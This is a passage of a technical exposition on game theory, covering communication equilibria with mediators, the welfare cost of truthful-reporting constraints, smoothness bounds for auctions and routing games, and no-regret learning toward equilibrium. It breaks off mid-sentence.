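Seller 1 has a permit for either the lane or the square, with equal probability, and must trade there. Only seller 1 knows which place the permit covers. Seller 2 has no private information and chooses between the beach and a corner that serves both the lane and the square. As before, neither seller earns anything in a place they both serve. The table lists seller 1's payoff, seller 2's payoff and welfare, in that order.

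| Seller 1's permit | Seller 2 at the corner | Seller 2 at the beach |
|---|---|---|
| Lane | 0, 2 (welfare 2 + ε) | ε, 1 (welfare 1 + ε) |
| Square | 0, ε (welfare 2 + ε) | 2, 1 (welfare 3) |

Ideally, seller 2 goes to the corner when seller 1 is in the lane and to the beach when seller 1 is in the square. This gives

OPT = ½(2 + ε) + ½ × 3 = (5 + ε)/2.

Let p be the probability that the mediator sends seller 2 to the corner after seller 1 reports "lane", and let q be the probability that the mediator does so after seller 1 reports "square".

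1. With a permit for the lane, seller 1 gets ε(1 − p) by being honest and ε(1 − q) by lying. Honesty requires p ≤ q.
2. With a permit for the square, seller 1 gets 2(1 − q) by being honest and 2(1 − p) by lying. Honesty requires q ≤ p.
3. So p = q, and the advice tells seller 2 nothing about the permit.
4. Seller 2 therefore expects ½ × 2 + ½ × ε = 1 + ε/2 from the corner and 1 from the beach, and would disobey any advice to go to the beach. This leaves only p = q = 1.

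In the only communication equilibrium, seller 2 always goes to the corner, as would happen without a mediator. Welfare is 2 + ε, and its ratio to OPT is (4 + 2ε)/(5 + ε), which tends to 4/5 as ε goes to 0.

The whole welfare loss comes from seller 1's ability to lie. Obedience rules out the beach, but even if seller 2 had to follow orders, the mediator would still need p = q, and always choosing the beach would yield only 2 + ε/2.

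No type of either seller benefits from the mediator's inability to inspect the permit. With inspection, seller 1 would get 2 instead of 0 when the permit is for the square, and would still get 0 when it is for the lane. Seller 2 would get 1.5 on average instead of 1 + ε/2. Before receiving the permit, seller 1 would gladly agree to an inspection.

The example depends on seller 1 lying for a very small gain. If the lane were worth nothing, a seller 1 with a permit for it would get 0 whatever happened and would be willing to tell the truth, so the mediator could reach the optimum of 2.5. A lane worth one cent lowers welfare in the best equilibrium by almost half a unit, even though seller 1 would need only a one-cent reward for reporting "lane" to tell the truth. There is still a loss when the gain from lying is larger. With a lane worth 0.5, the ratio is 5/5.5, or about 0.91.

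### Why B is honest and seller 1 is not

In a basic game, the formula W(a) − f(a_−i) gives players an incentive to choose the right action, because their own action can't change f(a_−i). But a report can change it, since the mediator uses reports to advise the others. If the mediator recommends an optimal profile for the reported types, a lie can't raise W, because honesty already leads to the highest possible welfare. A lie can benefit a player only by lowering f(a_−i), which happens when it steers the other players towards actions that are worth less on their own.

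Seller 1 does this when it has a permit for the lane but reports "square". The report moves seller 2 from the corner, which is worth 2 + ε on its own, to the beach, which is worth 1. Seller 1's payoff is welfare minus the value of seller 2's location on its own. Welfare falls by 1 and the subtracted value falls by 1 + ε, so seller 1 gains ε.

In the East–West game, A's payoff is 1 wherever A goes. B's payoff is therefore always W − 1, so B wants to maximise welfare, and requiring truthful reports doesn't reduce welfare in the best equilibrium. B's two types also want A in different places, while both of seller 1's types want seller 2 at the beach. When all types want the same outcome, their reports are useless to the mediator, because every type would give whichever report was most likely to bring about that outcome.

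East–West is not a basic game, because A always gets 1, but A will follow any advice and has nothing to report. In the variant where A gets a tiny bonus for joining B, the welfare loss comes from the obedience constraints rather than the truthful reporting constraints, so verifying B's type would not help.

By the same reasoning, requiring truthful reports does not reduce the best achievable welfare in a basic game if the optimal advice to the other players, taken alone, produces the same welfare whatever player i reports. The market game with one roomy market meets this condition if each trader earns only what they add to welfare. The other 99 traders fill 99 stalls whatever the last one reports, so the mediator can reach the optimum even though the traders' types are correlated.

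### Losing bad equilibria and good ones

When a mediator has to rely on reports, some Bayesian solutions are no longer equilibria. In the East–West game, this removes only the low end of the range of possible welfare, but in the game with two permits it removes everything above the minimum of 2 + ε. No Bayesian solution in the permit game yields less than that, because seller 2 can always ignore the advice and stay at the corner, and seller 2's payoff rises and falls with welfare.

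Both effects can occur in the same family of games. For the wider family that includes their pricing games, Dai and Merotto prove that every type of every player does at least as well in any communication equilibrium as without communication. A player can always send the mediator a random report drawn from the prior, as in the proof of the one-half guarantee, and respond as well as possible to the advice. This earns at least as much as playing without a mediator, and in equilibrium honest reporting must earn at least as much as this deviation. The worst communication equilibrium therefore gives players the same payoffs as having no mediator.

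They also prove that the best communication equilibrium falls strictly short of what a mediator who verified types could achieve, unless such a mediator would do best by saying nothing. Telling everyone everybody's type never works when players report their own, because a liar would influence the others and still learn as much about them as an honest player would. The mediator must withhold some information to be able to reward some reports with better information. Seller 1 can't be rewarded this way, having no decision to make and so no use for information.

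How much honesty costs depends on what the private information is about. In one of Dai and Merotto's examples, firms privately know the quality of their product, which raises both demand and production costs. A unit of quality raises demand by w and unit cost by 1 − w. Suppose there are two firms, and each loses half a unit of sales when it raises its own price by 1 and gains a quarter of a unit when its rival does. Their formulas then give three cases for the firms' joint profit:

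| Share of quality's effect that goes to demand | With verified types | With reported types |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1/11 | Sharing information can't raise profit | No useful communication, and no loss |
| Between 1/11 and 1/3 | Sharing can raise profit | No useful communication |
| 1/3 or more | Revealing everything is best | At most part of the gain |

In the middle case the firms would agree to share information before learning it, but neither would report it honestly afterwards. Paying firms for their reports would not help, unlike in seller 1's case. Seller 1 values seller 2's absence most when holding the permit for the square, which is also when the mediator wants seller 2 to stay away, so a small payment is enough to persuade the other type. Among the firms, as with private costs, the types that gain most from a rival's high price are those that would have to face lower ones. (Welfare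 here leaves out the customers, who may prefer that the firms not coordinate.)

First-price auctions, where the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid, show a similar difference between Bayes–Nash equilibria and Bayesian solutions. In *The Price of Stability for First Price Auction*, Jin and Lu (2022) prove that the price of stability for Bayes–Nash equilibria is 1 − 1/e² (about 0.865) when bidders' values are independent and 1 − 1/e when they are correlated. Both figures equal the price of anarchy. The auctions previously known to have the worst equilibria also had fully efficient ones, so Jin and Lu altered these auctions slightly until only the bad equilibrium remained.

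For Bayesian solutions the price of stability is 1. For example, if the values are 10 and 6, a mediator who knows them can tell both bidders to bid 6, with ties going to the stronger one. But this plan would fail if the mediator had to ask the bidders for their values. The stronger bidder could claim a value of 1, so that the mediator told the other to bid 1, and then win by bidding slightly more. Jin and Lu do not consider communication equilibria, where the mediator would have to prevent such lies.

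### The best communication equilibrium

For basic utility games, the known values of the price of stability are as follows.

| Types | Bayes–Nash equilibria | Communication equilibria | Bayesian solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 − 1/e ≈ 0.632 | Between 0.632 and 0.8 | 1 |
| Correlated | Of order 1/√n | At least of order 1/√n, at most 0.8 | 1 |

In October 2025, Fujii still gave a range of 1 − 1/e to 0.8 for the fraction of OPT that the best communication equilibrium guarantees when types are independent. The lower bound relies only on the mediator's ability to reproduce the best Bayes–Nash equilibrium, so it doesn't count any welfare gained from hearing reports. With correlated types, it is not known whether the best communication equilibrium always achieves some fixed fraction of OPT.

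Changing the numbers in the permit example doesn't lower the upper end. Let x be the probability that the permit is for the lane, let the beach be worth w times as much as the square, and let the lane's value shrink to zero. The ratio is then 1/(1 + (1 − x)w) when w is at most x, and raising w above x increases it. Its lowest value is 4/5, at x = w = 1/2.

Keeping reports truthful doesn't reduce welfare in the games with the largest losses from ignorance either. These include the market game and the random matching problem behind the figure of 1 − 1/e, at least if players may also stay at home for a payoff of 0. After the players report their lists, the mediator goes through the players in a fixed order. It promises each a place from their list whenever it can still keep all its earlier promises, if necessary by moving earlier players to other places on their lists. A player with a promise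 gets a place alone, which is the most anyone can get. A player without one would find every place on their list taken, whatever they had reported. Nobody therefore gains by lying, and the mediator fills as many places as possible.

A game with a ratio below 4/5 would need both a large loss from ignorance and types that want to mislead the mediator. Solving small games one at a time by linear programming gives no bound for a whole class. Dai and Merotto describe finding the equilibria with the highest total payoff as an open challenge even in the games they study, because advice that makes players report honestly must also be advice that the others want to follow.

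## Auctions, routing and other smooth games

Every communication equilibrium achieves at least half of OPT when types are independent and players share resources with diminishing returns. Many games fall outside that class. In an auction, most of the gain may go to the seller, so the winner gets much less than they add to welfare. In a routing game, drivers on a busy road delay one another. The proof based on a random lie to the mediator still works in such games, as long as the payoffs satisfy a smoothness inequality.

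### Two numbers that describe a game

Suppose for now that everyone knows the types. In Roughgarden's definition, a game is (λ, μ)-smooth if each player i has an action a*_i such that, for every action profile a,

Σ_i v_i(a*_i, a_−i) ≥ λ OPT − μ W(a).

The left side adds up what each player would get by switching to a*_i while the others kept their actions. If welfare is the sum of payoffs, the expected total can't exceed expected welfare in equilibrium, because no player gains by switching. So E W(a) ≥ λ OPT − μ E W(a), and expected welfare in every correlated equilibrium is at least λ/(1 + μ) of OPT.

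In Chicken, let a*_i be "yield" for both players.

| Starting point | Current total | Total if each player yields alone |
|---|---|---|
| Both yield | 12 | 12 |
| One dares | 9 | 8 |
| Both dare | 0 | 4 |

In the second row, the player who dares would get 6 by yielding, and the other already yields and keeps 2. The last column is always at least 4 plus 4/9 of the current total. Since OPT is 12, the game is smooth with λ = 1/3 and μ = −4/9, and every correlated equilibrium achieves at least (1/3)/(5/9) = 0.6 of OPT. This is exactly the price of anarchy for correlated equilibria in Chicken. (A negative μ is allowed as long as it exceeds −1. It is positive in the auctions and road networks below.)

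*Composable and Efficient Mechanisms* (2012), by Vasilis Syrgkanis and Éva Tardos, uses a weaker requirement called conditional smoothness. It lets the action a player switches to depend on the action they were about to take, but not on what the others do. Suppose two players each wear one of two colours, and each gets 1 if the colours match. If one player switches colour and the other doesn't, a mismatch becomes a match and vice versa, so the players' payoffs from switching alone add up to 2 − W(a). The game is therefore conditionally smooth with λ = μ = 1, which guarantees half the optimal welfare. The players get the same amount on average if each chooses a colour by tossing their own coin.

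A fixed switch to a randomly chosen colour would give the same guarantee here. Conditional switches are more useful when players need to hide their plans to disobey. Suppose an auctioneer sells two paintings in public, one after the other. A bidder who plans to disobey the mediator on the second painting may want to follow the advice on the first to avoid alerting rivals, so the bidder's actions depend on that advice.

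### Smoothness when types are private

Now give the players private types. Fujii makes two assumptions, as did the earlier work on Bayes–Nash equilibria. Types are independent, and a player's payoff depends on their own type and on everyone's actions but not on the other players' types, so we can write it as v_i(θ_i; a). Let δ_i(θ, a_i) be the action to which player i switches. The game is (λ, μ)-conditionally smooth if

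Σ_i v_i(θ_i; δ_i(θ, a_i), a_−i) ≥ λ max_a′ W(θ; a′) − μ W(θ; a)

for every type profile θ and every action profile a. The switch may depend on the whole of θ, which no player knows.

The second assumption rules out games like the one where ten players try to name the last digit of the sum of their private digits. That game is smooth with λ = 1 and μ = 0 at each type profile, which would guarantee all of OPT, but the players achieve only a tenth of it without a mediator.

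Fujii's lemma of 2023 covers communication equilibria that are also strategy-representable. For any such π, any player i and any switches δ_i,

E_θ E_a∼π(θ) [ v_i(θ_i; a) ] ≥ E_θ E_θ′ E_a∼π(θ′) [ v_i(θ_i; δ_i(θ, a_i), a_−i) ].

The left side is player i's expected payoff in equilibrium. On the right side, θ and θ′ are independent draws from the prior. The mediator's advice is based on θ′, while player i's switch is based on θ.

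In Fujii's proof, player i reports a false type θ′_i to a mediator who has already drawn a strategy profile s. The mediator recommends s_i(θ′_i) to player i, while the others play s_−i(θ_−i). Swapping the others' real types θ_−i with invented types θ′_−i turns these actions into the single profile s(θ′).

### The same inequality for every mediator

The lemma holds without strategy representability. Let π be any communication equilibrium. As in the proof for valid utility games, player i invents a type profile θ′ and reports θ′_i, so the mediator draws the advice a from π(θ′_i, θ_−i). The player then responds to a_i with δ_i((θ_i, θ′_−i), a_i), the switch for their true type and the types they invented for the others, rather than ignoring the advice as in that proof.

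This response is a plan of disobedience like any other, so the general constraint covers the whole deviation. Averaging over θ_i and θ′ gives

E_θ E_a∼π(θ) [ v_i(θ_i; a) ] ≥ E_θ E_θ′ E_a∼π(θ′_i, θ_−i) [ v_i(θ_i; δ_i((θ_i, θ′_−i), a_i), a_−i) ].

Types are independent, so we can exchange θ_−i and θ′_−i. The advice then comes from π(θ′), the switch becomes δ_i(θ, a_i), and the payoff still depends only on θ_i. This gives Fujii's inequality without requiring that a lottery over strategies can produce π. The argument relies on the full constraint against combined deviations, because the player first obtains advice by lying and then responds to it.

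Fujii's paper on the power of mediators removes the restriction only for valid utility games. In the abstract of *Bayes correlated equilibria, no-regret dynamics in Bayesian games* (Fujii, 2025), the conference version of the 2023 paper, Fujii still claims the welfare bounds only for the equilibria that the paper's learning procedure reaches, all of which are strategy-representable. The extension to smooth games in general follows from the derivation above.

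### Advice for one type profile, payoffs at another

Adding up the inequality over all players and applying conditional smoothness gives

E_θ E_a∼π(θ) [ W(θ; a) ] ≥ λ OPT − μ E_θ E_θ′ E_a∼π(θ′) [ W(θ; a) ].

The last term is the welfare of players with types θ who follow advice meant for types θ′, not the welfare of the equilibrium. If such players could do better than in equilibrium, the guarantee would shrink.

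The truthful reporting constraints rule this out when welfare is the sum of payoffs. Since player i's payoff doesn't depend on the others' types, player i's share of the last term is their average payoff from reporting a random type and then *obeying* the advice. In equilibrium this is no better than telling the truth. The last term is therefore at most the welfare of the equilibrium, so every communication equilibrium achieves at least λ/(1 + μ) of OPT.

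The proof uses the incentive constraints twice, each time with a false report that does not depend on the player's true type. As Fujii points out, the same guarantee would hold if players could only lie in this way, but such an equilibrium concept would be artificial because players know their types.

In an auction the problem doesn't arise. A bidder's payoff is the value of what they win minus what they pay, and welfare is the total value of what the bidders win, because payments only move money to the seller. Let P(a) be the total payment when the bids are a. *Composable and Efficient Mechanisms* defines smoothness for this setting by subtracting payments instead of welfare:

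Σ_i v_i(θ_i; δ_i(θ, a_i), a_−i) ≥ λ max_a′ W(θ; a′) − μ P(a).

Payments depend only on the bids, so it makes no difference whose types produced them. The lemma implies that the bidders' payoffs in equilibrium total at least λ OPT − μ E P. Adding the payments to both sides gives

E W ≥ λ OPT + (1 − μ) E P.

If μ is at most 1, the last term is not negative and can be dropped. If μ is greater than 1, we need a bound on payments. Bidders who can withdraw don't lose money on average, so expected total payments are at most expected welfare, which gives μ E W ≥ λ OPT. In both cases, every communication equilibrium has expected welfare of at least λ/max{1, μ} times OPT.

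Games in which a player's type determines their available actions need another version. Players with types θ may be unable to follow advice meant for θ′, just as a driver who lives in the north can't start from the south. *Universal smoothness*, which Roughgarden and Syrgkanis introduced, therefore compares two type profiles in one inequality. In Fujii's conditional version,

Σ_i v_i(θ; δ_i(θ, a_i), a_−i) ≥ λ max_a′ W(θ; a′) − μ W(θ′; a)

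for all θ and θ′ and every action profile a that is available at θ′. The switch δ_i(θ, a_i) must be available to player i's true type. The inequality subtracts the welfare of players whose types match their actions, which averages to exactly the equilibrium welfare. A single use of the incentive constraints is then enough for the guarantee of λ/(1 + μ), and welfare may exceed the sum of payoffs.

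| Version | What it subtracts | How the proof deals with the mismatch | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of payoffs | μ times welfare at θ | Nobody gains by reporting at random and obeying | λ/(1 + μ) |
| Auctions and other mechanisms with payments | μ times payments | Payments don't depend on types | λ/max{1, μ} |
| Universal | μ times welfare at θ′ | The inequality already covers two type profiles | λ/(1 + μ) |

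Bayesian valid utility games are universally smooth with λ = μ = 1, because a single function f gives the value of actions from different type profiles. This yields the familiar guarantee of half the optimal welfare.

### A first-price auction

In a first-price auction for one object, the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. Suppose the bidder with the highest value, θ_max, switches to bidding half of it. If this bid wins, the bidder gains θ_max/2. Otherwise somebody else is already bidding at least θ_max/2. In both cases the bidder's payoff is at least θ_max/2 − P(a), where P(a) is the winning bid before the switch. Any other bidder who switches to bidding half their own value can't lose money. The auction is therefore smooth with λ = 1/2 and μ = 1, and the guarantee is one half.

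A random bid improves λ. Syrgkanis lets a bidder with value θ draw a bid b between 0 and (1 − 1/e)θ, with density 1/(θ − b). High bids are more likely than low ones, in inverse proportion to the profit they leave. If the highest rival bid is p, the expected payoff is

∫ (θ − b) × 1/(θ − b) db = (1 − 1/e)θ − p,

where the integral runs over the winning bids, from p to (1 − 1/e)θ. For example, a bidder who values the object at 100 bids at most 63.2, and gains 33.2 on average against a rival bid of 30. If p is above the range, the bidder loses and gets 0, which is still enough. So λ rises to 1 − 1/e while μ stays at 1, and every communication equilibrium achieves at least 63.2% of OPT.

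Bidders can make this switch without knowing anything about their rivals, as in generalised second-price auctions. The guarantee for a single object therefore also holds when values are correlated and when the mediator can verify them.

With correlated values this guarantee is exact, even without a mediator. Suppose bidder A always values the object at 100, while B and C share a value x that both of them know. The probability that x is at most b is 100/(e(100 − b)) for b between 0 and 63.2, so x is 0 with probability 1/e, or about 37%. Competition leads B and C to both bid x, which leaves them no profit. If A bids b, A wins with probability 100/(e(100 − b)) and gains 100 − b, so every bid in the range gives A an expected payoff of 100/e, or 36.8. Bidding 0 is therefore a best response if A wins ties at 0.

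In this equilibrium A wins only when x is 0, which contributes 36.8 to expected welfare. Otherwise B or C wins, which contributes the average of x, 26.4. The total is 63.2, compared with an OPT of 100. The rival bids follow the distribution that makes A indifferent about how much to bid, which is the hardest case for A's random bid.

Jin and Lu proved that Bayes–Nash equilibria achieve at least 86.5% of OPT when values are independent. A smoothness proof can't establish this bound, because a single-object proof based only on how much a bidder could gain from a fixed switch would also apply to A, B and C.

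### Bidders who must decide before hearing the advice

The random bid ignores the mediator's advice, so the bound also covers coarse equilibria. In a coarse equilibrium, players decide before hearing the advice whether to follow it or choose their own action. Fujii considers this unnatural in most settings, because a player who has heard the advice could still disobey it. But coarse equilibria describe the long-run play of some simple learning rules.

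They can be much less efficient than equilibria in which bidders respond to the advice. Suppose everybody knows that one bidder values an object at 100 and the other at 10. The mediator draws x from the distribution above and tells both to bid x. If x is 0, the weak bidder wins the tie, and otherwise the strong bidder does. (The mediator can settle ties by adding a penny to one of the bids.)

- The strong bidder gets 36.8 on average. Any fixed bid b would win with probability 100/(e(100 − b)) and so would also bring 36.8 at most.
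- The weak bidder gets 10/e, or about 3.7. A fixed bid b would bring (10 − b) times the same probability, which is never more than 3.7.

Neither bidder would choose in advance to ignore the advice. The weak bidder wins 37% of the time, so welfare is 100 − 90/e, or 66.9. Welfare approaches 63.2 as the weak bidder's value shrinks to 0. The arrangement fails if bidders can react to the advice they receive, because a strong bidder told to bid 0 could win for certain by bidding a few pennies.

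For one object, the guarantees compare as follows.

| Equilibrium class | Values | Share of OPT guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Pure Nash equilibria | Known | 1 |
| Bayes–Nash equilibria | Independent | 0.865 |
| Communication equilibria and Bayesian solutions | Independent | Between 0.632 and 0.865 |
| All three classes with private values | Correlated | 0.632 |
| Coarse correlated equilibria | Known | 0.632 |

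The range in the third row combines the smoothness bound with the fact that both classes contain every Bayes–Nash equilibrium.

Hartline, Syrgkanis and Tardos show in *No-Regret Learning in Bayesian Games* that a smoothness proof for publicly known values also gives a welfare guarantee when the values are private. Fujii identifies their equilibrium class as agent-normal-form coarse correlated equilibria, where players know their type when they decide whether to follow the advice. Caragiannis and co-authors study generalised second-price auctions and let the mediator know the types too, which gives a coarse version of the Bayesian solution. Jin and Lu use both this coarse version and ordinary Bayesian solutions to bound the price of stability in first-price auctions.

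| Work | Games | Equilibrium class |
|---|---|---|
| Roughgarden | Smooth games | Coarse correlated equilibria for known types, Bayes–Nash for private ones |
| Syrgkanis | Smooth and universally smooth games | Bayes–Nash |
| *Composable and Efficient Mechanisms* | Conditionally smooth mechanisms | Correlated equilibria for known types, Bayes–Nash for private ones |
| Hartline and colleagues | Smooth mechanisms | Agent-normal-form coarse correlated equilibria |
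| Caragiannis and colleagues | Generalised second-price auctions | Coarse Bayesian solutions |
| Jin and Lu | First-price auctions of one object | Bayes–Nash; Bayesian solutions and their coarse version for the price of stability |
| Fujii (2023) | Conditionally smooth games and mechanisms | Strategy-representable communication equilibria |

Two of the three results for coarse equilibria with private types concern specific auctions, and the third concerns mechanisms with payments. The mismatch between advice and types may be the reason. As Fujii notes, with ordinary smoothness the lemma also holds for coarse equilibria, but the bound for sums of payoffs needs a second step. That step compares honesty with reporting another type and obeying the advice, an option that a player in a coarse equilibrium doesn't have.

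### Selling many objects at once

Suppose a seller auctions several objects at the same time in separate first-price auctions. A bidder who wants only one of two bicycles, each worth 100 to her, must decide where to bid. Her best choice depends on what the other bidders want, so a bid based only on her own values no longer ensures a good outcome.

Syrgkanis proves that this market is smooth if bidders can put price tags on the objects in a bundle so that the tags add up to the bundle's value, and the tags in any smaller bundle add up to no more than that smaller bundle's value. For the two bicycles, the tags could be 100 and 0. Such tags always exist when extra objects bring diminishing returns.

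1. Find the bundle that the bidder would receive in the optimal allocation.
2. Put price tags on the objects in that bundle.
3. Make a separate random bid on each object, as in the auction of one object, with the tag in place of the bidder's value.
4. Bid 0 on everything else.

Each object in the bundle contributes at least (1 − 1/e) times its tag, minus its current price. The optimal allocation gives each object to at most one bidder, so the current prices add up to at most the seller's revenue. The parameters are again λ = 1 − 1/e and μ = 1. For independent valuations, this result raised the known guarantee for Bayes–Nash equilibria from 25% to 63.2% of the optimal welfare. Simultaneous second-price auctions can guarantee at most 50%, even when everybody knows the valuations.

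If the only restriction is that a bundle is never worth more than the sum of its parts, the tags may add up to less than the bundle's value. Syrgkanis's welfare guarantee then falls to (1 − 1/e)/ln m for m objects, or about 21% for 20 objects.

With a mediator, the first step requires the random lie because the optimal bundle depends on the rivals' valuations. The 63.2% guarantee then holds for every communication equilibrium with independent valuations. If the mediator can verify valuations, bidders can't lie about them, so this proof no longer applies.

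In *Composable and Efficient Mechanisms*, Syrgkanis and Tardos prove that many markets made up of smooth auctions are themselves smooth, whether the auctions run at the same time or in sequence. This removes the need to analyse every such market from scratch. Fujii's list of component auctions includes first-price auctions, second-price auctions, and all-pay auctions, in which losers also pay their bids. *The Price of Anarchy in Auctions* calls results "extension theorems" when they extend a guarantee from simple equilibria to more general ones, such as from equilibria with known values to equilibria with private values.

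Adding a mediator to an auction creates a new mechanism in which bidders report their values to the mediator, who suggests bids. Honest reporting is an equilibrium of this mechanism, but Fujii leaves open how best to interpret it.

### Drivers with private destinations

In a routing game, a driver's type is their origin and destination, which determine the available routes. The players now minimise costs, so the smoothness inequality changes direction:

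Σ_i cost_i(a_i^θ, a_−i) ≤ λ C(a^θ) + μ C(a).

Here C is the total delay, a^θ is the best set of routes for the types θ, and a can be any set of routes available at some other type profile θ′. By the same argument as before, the expected total delay in equilibrium is at most λ/(1 − μ) times the optimum.

Suppose the delay on each road equals the number of drivers using it. If y drivers use a road in a^θ and z drivers use it in a, any driver who switches to it alone finds at most z + 1 drivers there, including themselves. Between them, the y drivers who would switch face a delay of at most y(z + 1) on that road. For whole numbers,

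y(z + 1) ≤ (5/3)y² + (1/3)z².

The total delay on the road is y² under a^θ and z² under a, so summing over all roads gives λ = 5/3 and μ = 1/3. The total delay in equilibrium is at most (5/3)/(2/3) = 2.5 times the optimum. The same bound holds if roads also have fixed travel times, or if extra drivers slow some roads more than others.

The inequality depends only on the number of cars, so it holds even when the y drivers come from one type profile and the z drivers from another. The game is therefore universally smooth, and the bound covers every communication equilibrium with independent types. Syrgkanis obtains similar results for Bayes–Nash equilibria when players privately know how much traffic they add, as a haulage firm might know how many lorries it will send.

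The figure of 2.5 can't be improved. Consider three drivers and six roads, where each driver has a short route and a long one:

| Driver | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A1, B1 | A2, A3, B2 |
| 2 | A2, B2 | A1, A3, B3 |
| 3 | A3, B3 | A1, A2, B1 |

If all three take their long routes, each A road carries two drivers and each B road carries one. Each driver's delay is 2 + 2 + 1 = 5, for a total of 15. If driver 1 switched to the short route, A1 would carry three drivers and B1 two, so the delay would still be 5. The same is true of the others, so this is an equilibrium. If all three took their short routes, each would have a delay of 2, for a total of 6.

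A navigation service that asks drivers where they are going and suggests routes is a mediator of this kind. Even if the service is careless or malicious, the expected total delay in equilibrium is at most 2.5 times the optimum, as long as the drivers' trips are independent and drivers can lie about where they are going.

A service that tracks the cars may know the trips without drivers' reports. As with resource sharing, the guarantee is then relative to the best strategy profile instead of the optimum. The expected delay is at most 2.5 times that profile's, even when trips are correlated.

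## Players who learn by repeating the game

The welfare bounds apply once players are in an equilibrium, but finding one can be hard. Computing even an approximate Bayes–Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete for two players with a fixed number of actions, so a fast method would also solve a class of difficult fixed-point problems. A linear program can find a communication equilibrium, but it grows exponentially with the number of players. In *Bayes correlated equilibria and no-regret dynamics*, Fujii shows how players can get close to a communication equilibrium by repeating the game many times and each adjusting to their own record, without solving the game.

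### Regret at a crossing

Two drivers meet at the same crossing every day. In an example from a talk by Fujii, if one goes and the other stops, the one who goes gets 4 and the one who stops gets 3. If both stop, each gets 1, and if both go, each gets 0. Suppose you are one of the drivers and your first ten days went as follows.

| You | The other driver | Days | You earned | The other action would have earned |
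|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Stops | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Go | Goes | 4 | 0 | 12 |
| Stop | Goes | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Stop | Stops | 3 | 3 | 12 |

You earned 14. Either always going or always stopping would have earned 20, so your ordinary, or external, regret is 6. Swap regret allows a separate replacement for each action. If you had stopped on the days you went and gone on the days you stopped, you would have earned 14 + 12 = 26, so your swap regret is 12.

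In general, let u_i^t(a) be what action a would have earned player i in round t, given what the others did. If player i draws an action from the lottery π_i^t in round t, swap regret after T rounds is

max_φ Σ_t E_a∼π_i^t [ u_i^t(φ(a)) − u_i^t(a) ],

where φ replaces each action with another. The comparison holds the other players' behaviour fixed, even though they might have reacted to the change.

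Swap regret is at most twice ordinary regret when a player has two actions, but with more actions it can be large even when ordinary regret is zero. This would happen to the strong bidder in the first-price auction where the mediator sometimes recommends a bid of 0. No fixed bid does better than following the advice, but following it except to bid a few pennies whenever it recommends 0 does.

The replacement φ has the same form as a plan to disobey a mediator. Foster and Vohra, Hart and Mas-Colell, and Blum and Mansour used this connection to show that if every player's swap regret grows more slowly than T, the record of play approaches a correlated equilibrium. Although the players choose independently each day, their record can be correlated. If the drivers take turns going, for example, their record looks the same as if they had obeyed a traffic signal.

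### Acting as another type

Now suppose the players have types, which are drawn at random each round. Before learning their type, player i chooses a plan for round t that assigns each type θ_i a lottery π_i^t(θ_i) over actions. After the round, the players reveal their plans to one another. Player i can then calculate u_i^t(θ_i, a), the average payoff of action a for type θ_i against the others' plans, given what θ_i implies about the others' types.

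The simplest extension of swap regret lets each type replace its own actions. When this regret grows more slowly than T for every player, play approaches an agent-normal-form correlated equilibrium, where players may still gain by misreporting their types. This regret does not measure that gain, as four days of a matching game illustrate. Player 1 has two equally likely types, and each player gets 1 when their colours match.

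| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 2 | Red | Blue | Red | Blue |
| Plan for player 1's first type | Red | Blue | Red | Blue |
| Plan for player 1's second type | Red | Red | Blue | Blue |

The first type matches on all four days and the second on two, so player 1 expects 3 matches in total. The second type can't gain by replacing red or blue, because each colour is right half the time. But if it followed the first type's plan, player 1 would expect 4 matches.

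Fujii's untruthful swap regret includes this alternative. It compares the record with what the player would have earned by acting as type ψ(θ_i) and then altering the resulting action with φ:

R_i^T = max_ψ,φ Σ_t E_θᵢ [ E_a∼π_i^t(ψ(θᵢ)) u_i^t(θ_i, φ(θ_i, a)) − E_a∼π_i^t(θᵢ) u_i^t(θ_i, a) ].

In the example it is 1 after four days and T/4 if the pattern continues for T days. The second step also matters because, if the first type wanted to avoid player 2's colour and always wore the opposite one, the second type could still gain by copying that plan and reversing every colour.

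### Why low regret leads to equilibrium

Let π be the average of the players' plans over all T rounds:

π(θ; a) = (1/T) Σ_t π_1^t(θ_1; a_1) × … × π_n^t(θ_n; a_n).

A mediator can reproduce this distribution from the records by picking one of the T rounds at random, looking up each player's plan for that round, and drawing the player's advice from the plan's lottery for the type they report. Suppose player i reports ψ(θ_i) instead of θ_i and plays φ(θ_i, a_i) when advised to play a_i.

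1. Once the mediator has picked round t, the false report affects only player i's own advice, which now comes from π_i^t(ψ(θ_i)). The other players' advice depends on their own plans and reports.
2. Given t, player i's advice contains no information about the others' actions. Any action b therefore earns u_i^t(θ_i, b) on average.
3. Averaged over rounds and types, the gain from lying and disobeying is therefore the sum in the definition of R_i^T, evaluated at this ψ and φ, divided by T.
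4. R_i^T is the largest value this sum can take, so the gain is at most R_i^T/T.

If R_i^T grows more slowly than T for every player, the largest possible gain shrinks to zero, and average play approaches a communication equilibrium. The proof doesn't require independent types, and it allows players to keep changing their plans forever.

After finitely many rounds, a player may still be able to gain a small amount ε. This is an average over types, so a type with probability 1% could gain up to 100ε. The welfare guarantees weaken only gradually. In resource-sharing games with independent types, each player's incentive constraint now holds with an error of up to ε, and carrying these errors through the proof based on the random lie gives expected welfare of at least (OPT − nε)/2. (Fujii notes that the learning method also extends to games where a player's type determines their available actions.)

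### What independent learners can't reach

In each round, the players' plans form a type-wise product distribution. Average play is an equal mixture of these distributions, so it is always strategy-representable. Zhang, Farina and Sandholm (2023), in *Mediator Interpretation and Faster Learning Algorithms for Linear Correlated Equilibria*, call such an outcome a "private" communication equilibrium, because the mediator passes no information between players.

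In the colour game, players who learn independently therefore succeed at most three times in four on average, however long they play, while a mediator who hears reports can ensure they always succeed. In the market game, 100 traders fill at most 19 stalls a day on average. They see one another's past plans, but the roomy market is chosen at random every day, so those plans don't help them decide where to go today. In a different game where their permits stayed the same, they could find the roomy market by trial and error.

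Low regret doesn't guarantee that the players do even as well as they would with the best strategies. If both players in the colour game keep tossing their own coins, they succeed only half the time, but neither has any regret, so neither has a reason to stop.

### A learning method in three steps

There are too many combinations of ψ and φ to check one by one. A player with 10 types and 5 actions has 10¹⁰ ways to choose ψ and 5⁵⁰ ways to choose φ, or about 10⁴⁵ combinations. Fujii keeps regret low against all of them in three steps.

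**Transformations as matrices.** Write the player's plan as a list x with one probability for each type and action. Acting as another type and then altering the action turns x into a new list Qx, where Q is a matrix. If the second type copies the first and reverses the colour, for example, Q is

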